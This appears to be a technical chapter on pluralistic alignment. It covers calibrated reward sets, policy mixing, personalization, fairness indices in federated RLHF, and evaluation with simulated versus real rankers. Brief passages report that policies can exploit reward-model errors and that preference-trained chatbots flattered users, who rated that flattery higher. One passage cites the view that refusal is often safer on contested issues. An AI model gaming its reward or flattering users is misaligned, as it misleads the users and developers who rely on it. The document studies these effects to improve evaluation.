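Developers can avoid much of this conflict if they don't need a single policy. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose learning a small set of weighted reward functions and training one policy on each. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of replies, the total weight of the reward functions that favor one reply equals the share of people who prefer it. Developers need several people's votes on each pair, but don't need to know who cast them.

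In the three-answer case, a reward that orders the answers A, C, B with weight 0.8 and one that orders them B, C, A with weight 0.2 are perfectly calibrated. What each ranker gets depends on how developers use the resulting policies:

| Use of the two policies | Ranker 1 | Ranker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw one according to its weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Let each user choose one | 1 | 1 |
| Show both answers | 1, minus extra reading | 1, minus extra reading |

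Drawing a policy at random is random dictatorship again, so all of the improvement comes from letting users choose or letting them read both answers. Halpern and colleagues also suggest merging the policies' outputs into one consensus statement, which might look like C.

Developers can't tell from calibration what the camps really are. The population with three camps has the same win rates, so a set of policies with the rankings A, C, B (60%), C, A, B (20%) and B, A, C (20%) is also perfectly calibrated. Ranker 2 would still find a policy that answers B, but that policy would rank A, her least favorite, second.

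A small set is enough for approximate calibration. If developers could draw people at random and learn their rewards, the expected squared error with *K* people would be at most 1/(4*K*). With 25 people, that limit is 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that a set whose size is proportional to 1/ε is always enough for an average squared error of ε. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for a single prompt with known win rates, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

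In practice, the method trains the rewards one at a time. It fits each new reward to the part of the vote shares that the current set still gets wrong, then recalculates the weights. The amount of training grows in proportion to the number of rewards, and each reward needs its own fine-tuned policy.

On four datasets, sets of two to four rewards often had lower calibration error than the best possible single reward that always sides with the majority. That standard is easy to beat. In the three-answer case, such a reward has a squared error of 0.04 on each pair, but a single Bradley–Terry reward has an error of only 0.006 if developers use its predicted probabilities. The better reason to use several rewards is that each represents a coherent point of view, which one reward's probabilities can't provide. The rewards ranked replies to new prompts differently, but the researchers simulated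 fine-tuning by picking the reply each reward scored highest among 100 samples, so they didn't test finished policies.

They also worry that a set could include extreme views, and prove that developers can remove outliers without losing much calibration. Their test for outliers could exclude ranker 2's reward. Her order disagrees with a randomly chosen person's on 80% of pairs, while ranker 1's disagrees on 20%, the lowest possible. If developers removed every reward with more than three times the lowest possible disagreement, they would remove hers. The squared error would rise only from 0 to 0.04, but none of the remaining favorites would mention the Pell Grant.

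### Steering by weights or by user

Instead of offering a few fixed policies, developers can let users set the weights on different rewards. The exact solution for a policy with a KL penalty makes this possible without retraining for every setting. If π₁ and π₂ are the best policies for rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂ with the same reference policy and the same λ, then the best policy for *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂, with weights summing to one, is

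$$\pi_w(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_1(y\mid x)^{w_1}\,\pi_2(y\mid x)^{w_2}.$$

Multiplying the policies in this way can favor a compromise answer that picking one policy at random would not. With λ = 0.25 in the three-answer case, ranker 1's policy gives A 82% of the time and C 17%, and ranker 2's gives B 82% and C 17%. Choosing between the two policies by coin toss gives C 17% of the time, while multiplying them with equal weights gives C 43% of the time, because C is the only answer to which both policies assign substantial probability.

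For a language model, the formula applies to whole replies, and there are far too many of them to list. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each next word only approximates the formula, and it requires running both models. *Rewarded soups* (Ramé, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) averages the parameters of separately fine-tuned networks, so only one network has to run. This takes less computation, but the averaged network need not match the formula.

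Users also have to know what to ask for. A student who has never heard of the Pell Grant won't increase the weight on it. Anyone who ignores the setting gets the default, so developers still have to choose one policy for users whose preferences conflict.

Developers can learn a separate reward from each person's choices, which removes the need for a setting. Park and colleagues learn features shared by all labelers and fit a reward to each person, or to each cluster of people when individuals supply too little data. Because the features are shared, developers have to estimate only a short list of weights for each new user.

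Even so, a minority user may wait longer for answers that suit her. Suppose 80% of users are like ranker 1 and 20% are like ranker 2, both rankers have choice sharpness β = 1, and the system has these figures. After a new user picks B over A once, there is only a 40% chance that she is like ranker 2. The chance rises to 65% after two such picks and 93% after four. A system that acts on its best guess may therefore treat her as a member of the majority at first.

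The system would also infer her family's income, which she may not want a company to store. Halpern and colleagues warn that extreme personalization can reinforce people's biases and create echo chambers, which is partly why they prefer a small set of policies. For contested or sensitive issues, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than an answer from any of the policies.

A personal policy removes most of a user's reason to lie about her preferences. If the preferences she reports affect only the answers she gets, exaggerating them gives her answers that suit her less well. She might still lie to get something the developers refuse to give, such as help with a scam, so they would need Gârbacea's shared safety limits.

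### Decisions that bind everyone

Neither proportional answers nor separate policies can satisfy everyone when people disagree about who should receive a particular kidney. Two doctors could consult separate policies, but only one patient can receive the organ. The same problem arises with a food bank's delivery or a powerful AI system that two nations share.

Developers could still pick a person at random for each kidney and follow that person's view, so that each view decided its share of cases over time. But two patients with identical records could then fare differently because of the draw, which many people would find hard to accept. If the nations make a single irreversible choice, the losing side gets no later turn. They would have to agree on a compromise or accept the lottery before knowing its result.

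It isn't always obvious which decisions are shared. College advice to one student can affect others because selective colleges have a limited number of places. If the chatbot helps ranker 1 write a better essay, he may take a place that would otherwise have gone to ranker 2.

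## Measuring what each ranker gained and lost

Whichever method developers use to train a policy, they need to check afterwards whom it helped and whom it hurt. The following procedure keeps the losses visible:

1. Before training, choose a baseline policy to compare the new one with.
2. Set aside some prompts and some rankers, and use none of their labels in training.
3. Have each ranker judge replies from both policies without knowing which is which.
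4. Record every ranker's change before calculating any average.
5. Then report the average change, the lowest change, the spread between rankers, and the share of rankers who are worse off.

Whether a ranker gains or loses can depend on the baseline. Always answering C gives each ranker 0.067 more than the reference policy does, but compared with the pooled policy at λ = 0.25, ranker 1 loses 0.39 and ranker 2 gains 0.59. A company that replaces a pooled policy should report both comparisons. Customers will notice the change from the pooled policy, but only the comparison with the reference policy measures the total effect of preference training on them.

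Developers need to hold some rankers out of training because most users never label anything. Ding and colleagues tested their policies on new prompts for the simulated people in the training data and on simulated people who were not in it. For both, they reported the average prediction quality, the average for the worst-predicted tenth, and the average for a group they chose to prioritize.

The worst-off tenth can contain different people under each policy, so its average can fail to show that someone has lost utility. In the three-answer case, a policy of half C and half B gives the rankers 0.3 and 0.8, and a policy of half A and half C gives them 0.8 and 0.3. The lowest utility is 0.3 under both policies, but ranker 2 loses 0.5 when the company switches from the first to the second. Developers should therefore report the largest individual loss as well as the lowest utility.

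Averages within a group can also hide losses. If 80 members of a group gain 0.1 each and 20 lose 0.3 each, the group's average rises by 0.02. A report that treats the group as a single ranker would show only that gain.

### Comparing the measures

The table gives five measures of what ranker 2 gained or lost relative to the reference policy.

| Ranker 2 | Always A | Half A, half C | Always C |
|---|---|---|---|
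| Change in utility | −0.53 | −0.23 | +0.07 |
| Change in standard deviations | −1.30 | −0.57 | +0.16 |
| Win rate (a tie counts as half) | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| Favorable pairings (a tie counts as favorable) | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Regret | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Dividing the change in a ranker's utility by the standard deviation of that utility under the baseline removes the unit, so tripling all of a ranker's utilities would leave the second row unchanged. But the result depends on how varied the baseline's answers are. Switching to a policy that always answers A raises ranker 1's utility by 0.47, or 1.1 standard deviations. If the baseline had instead answered C 98% of the time and A and B 1% each, the switch would have raised ranker 1's utility by only 0.40, but that would be 5.6 standard deviations.

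Win rates require only an order, so they are easy to collect. They don't show the small improvement from always answering C because, for ranker 2, C beats A as often as it loses to B. They can also give the wrong direction for a change. Suppose a new policy's replies are 0.05 better for a ranker on eight prompts out of ten and 0.6 worse on the other two. The policy wins 80% of the comparisons, but her average utility falls by 0.08. This could easily happen to ranker 2 if an update improved the chatbot's style but removed the Pell Grant from the few answers where she needed it.

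The favorable pairings come from matching replies one to one, as in the robot test, where a score of 100% means that the new policy stochastically dominates the old one. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) states this condition in terms of thresholds, requiring that the chance of reaching at least a given level of utility not fall at any level. The largest fall at any threshold equals the share of pairings that must fail. Ranker 2's chance of getting B drops from one-third to zero whether the new policy is "half A, half C" or "always C", so a third of the pairings fail in each case, even though one policy lowers her average utility and the other raises it. A score of 100% is therefore strong evidence that a ranker hasn't lost, but a lower score doesn't show that she has.

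Regret compares the policy with the best one for that ranker alone. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* recommends measuring it for minority groups and calls it "minority regret". We can't tell from a regret of 0.4 whether training helped ranker 2 unless we also know her regret under the reference policy, which was 0.47. The same paper suggests measuring "pluralism fidelity", which is how closely the mix of outputs matches the mix of human responses. Random dictatorship matches people's first choices exactly, yet it leaves ranker 2 worse off than the reference policy does.

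### Fairness indices and the federated study

A fairness index summarizes how equal the rankers' scores are. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, used the following one, averaged over questions:

$$\text{index}=\frac{1}{1+(\text{SD}/\text{mean})^2},$$

where SD and mean are the standard deviation and average of the groups' scores. The index is 1 if every group has the same score.

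In *federated* training, each group keeps its own data and sends only scores to a central server. The groups here were countries in a collection of Pew surveys with 2,554 multiple-choice questions. For each country, a small network predicted the share of people who would choose each option. The server trained Gemma-2B-it, a small language model, either to estimate those shares or to rank the options by popularity. Each country's network scored the model's answers. The server then combined the scores into one reward by taking their minimum, average or maximum, or by using an adaptive rule that gave more weight to countries with low past scores.

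The table shows the ranking results when the reward gave credit for each option placed correctly, with more credit for the top places. The first row shows the model after fine-tuning on example answers but before this training.

| | Fairness index | Average score | Worst country's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Adaptive rule | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
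| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule has the best index and the best average, but simple averaging has a slightly higher score for the worst-off country. The paper's text says the adaptive rule has the highest worst-country score, about 0.61, but its table lists that figure as the average. The worst-country scores differ by only 0.01 to 0.03, and the paper gives no margins of error for these differences, so they don't establish which method is best for the worst-off country.

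When the model estimated shares, the index was about 0.99 for nearly every method if the researchers scored the estimates by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the estimated shares are proportional to the true ones. It no longer separated good methods from bad:

| | Fairness index | Average cosine score | Worst country's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Trained on cosine similarity | 0.99 | about 0.92 | about 0.90 |
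| Trained on rank correlation | 0.99 | about 0.74 | about 0.71 |

Training on rank correlation made the average country worse off, by this measure, than the worst-off country had been before, yet the index rose.

The index ignores the level of the scores, so a policy that gave everyone 0.1 would get a perfect 1. It also barely drops when only one of many groups loses. If 19 countries score 0.9 and one scores 0.5, the index is still 0.99. The worst country's score would reveal both problems.

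The high index also made the adaptive rule nearly redundant. Srewa and colleagues designed the rule to switch to simple averaging whenever the index is at least 0.9. With cosine similarity as the reward, the index started at 0.97, so the rule probably used simple averaging throughout. Many of the two methods' results are identical to two decimal places. The high scores also suggest that the countries' answers didn't conflict much, and the researchers acknowledge that agreement between groups may be easy to reach on their dataset.

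### How many comparisons are enough

A win rate near 50% has a standard error of √(0.25/*n*) when it comes from *n* independent comparisons. With 50 prompts, as in the MaxMin-RLHF experiment, that is 7 percentage points. To compare two policies with true win rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ against the same baseline, the number of comparisons needed for each policy is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

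The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from a 50% one takes roughly 1,600 comparisons per policy. Testing whether a single policy's win rate differs from 50% takes about half as many. Developers need these sample sizes for each ranker or group they want to report separately.

Noise is especially misleading for the worst-off group, whose win rate it tends to understate. Suppose a policy has a true win rate of 55% with each of ten groups, and developers collect 50 comparisons per group. The lowest measured win rate will be about 44% on average, and about two of the ten groups will appear to have lost. Developers can avoid this bias by using half of each group's comparisons to identify the worst-off group and the other half to estimate its win rate.

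Few people will make hundreds of comparisons, so individual results will usually be too noisy to show who lost, but the spread of results can still show whether some people did. If everyone's true win rate were 55%, measured rates from 50 comparisons each would have a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the observed standard deviation is 9 points, the true rates must have a standard deviation of about √(9² − 7²), or 5.7 points. If the true rates are normally distributed around 55%, about a fifth of people would then have a true win rate below 50%.

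Ratings can reveal smaller differences than rankings because they record how much better one reply is than another. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people who had contributed to the PRISM dataset returned about two years later to try four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model, and the second was the same model after DPO on everyone's pooled preferences. The third, the personalized model, had also learned from each person's own preferences, and the fourth received a description of the person in its prompt. Each participant talked to all four on four topics. Their final rankings showed no reliable difference between the pooled and personalized models (*p* = 0.31), but their ratings put the personalized model 1.5 points ahead on a 100-point scale (*p* = 0.035 after correction for multiple tests).

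The pooled model's average rating was also 4.3 points higher than the ordinary model's. This is encouraging evidence for pooled training with real people, but many of them could still be worse off despite an average gain of that size.

### Scoring with the training reward

A policy may score well on its training reward by exploiting the reward's errors. Srewa and colleagues trained and evaluated policies with the same rewards, which compared the model's answers with the small networks' predictions rather than directly with the survey results. If a network's predictions for a country were wrong, a policy that repeated the errors would appear to serve that country well.

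Developers have to evaluate the finished policy's replies, not just the reward model's accuracy. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) studied how annotators weigh conflicting principles, such as being accurate and reducing a patient's anxiety. They found that reward models trained on human preferences can closely reproduce the annotators' priorities, but that a language model trained with RLHF may not.

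Judgments from real people avoid this problem but have their own biases. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, each extra 100 characters in a chatbot's first reply multiplied its odds of being someone's favorite by 1.57. The two models trained on preferences wrote longer replies, and adjusting for length greatly reduced the pooled model's advantage over the ordinary one. The two models also flattered people more, and participants rated flattering replies higher. A higher rating after a short conversation may therefore overstate what a ranker has gained.

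### Simulated rankers and real people

Many of the experiments described so far used language models in place of people. Kirk and colleagues tested this substitution by having GPT-4o play each of their participants, using that person's demographics and written description of their values. In one version, the simulated participant ranked the real person's conversations. In the other, it held its own conversations with the four chatbots before ranking.

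| | Average rank correlation with the person | Same favorite as the person |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40% |
| Simulated, holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 32% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 69% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 25% |

Averaged over everyone, the simulated rankings gave the four chatbots almost the same relative strengths as the human rankings, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Correlations over only four chatbots can easily come out too high, and the version given people's own conversations put the top two in the wrong order. Even if the averages were perfect, developers couldn't use them to find out which rankers lost.

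Some of the error came from the order in which the chatbots were listed. When the simulated participants held their own conversations, they ranked the chatbot listed first as best 45% of the time and the one listed last 7% of the time. Real participants showed only a slight preference for the last position. Randomizing the order keeps this bias from favoring one policy on average, but the bias still adds noise to each simulated person's ranking.

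More information about a person only slightly improves a language model's predictions of their preferences. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators, who could prefer either of two replies or neither. They gave language models up to eight of an annotator's earlier judgments, sometimes with that annotator's spoken explanations, and asked the models to predict new judgments. The setup they recommend correctly predicted 58% of judgments about harmlessness and 56% about helpfulness. Averaged over all the setups, the predictions were not reliably better than always guessing the person's most common answer. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found that more detailed descriptions of people didn't systematically improve simulated judgments about visual designs.

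The predictions were worst for people who often disagreed with the other annotators, whom a per-ranker evaluation most needs to represent. When an annotator departed from the majority, the models gave the right answer 37% of the time for harmlessness and 36% for helpfulness, only slightly above the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers. He and colleagues take this as a sign that the models capture something individual, since a prediction based on the majority would always be wrong in these cases.

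*Whose Norms?* (2026) found a related weakness in models' predictions about cultural norms. Models could match the majority's choice without matching how many people made it, and they did not reliably identify the situations people disagreed about. Even the best model's uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.24 with people's uncertainty.

A simulated judge can rank methods differently from people. Ding and colleagues had 13 people rank replies from four policies in 96 cases by how well each reply suited a described person. On average, the raters put the policy trained on randomly chosen human labels last, while the language model DeepSeek put it first. Reversing the order of the replies also changed DeepSeek's top choice in 42 of the 96 cases. DeepSeek had agreed with 79% of the preferences in the simulated dataset, so predicting simulated preferences well may be weak evidence that a judge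 agrees with people.

The human rankings are not a reliable standard here either. In the 20 cases with more than one rater, two raters agreed on only 48% of pairs, no better than chance. They were guessing what synthetic people would like from descriptions of them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that when human answers are unstable, a language model's agreement with them is meaningless. Before using human judgments to validate a simulator, developers should have people judge replies by their own preferences and ask them some of the questions more than once.

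Developers can also combine the two kinds of judgment. They collect simulated judgments on many replies and real ones on a random subset, then use the average difference between the two on that subset to correct the overall simulated average. For a given precision, this cuts the number of real judgments needed by at most a fraction *r*², where *r* is the correlation between simulated and real judgments. A correlation of 0.7 could cut the number by about half, but a correlation of 0.2 would cut it by only 4%. Each group would also need a separate correction, so a group that is hard to simulate would still have to supply nearly as many real judgments as it would without simulation.
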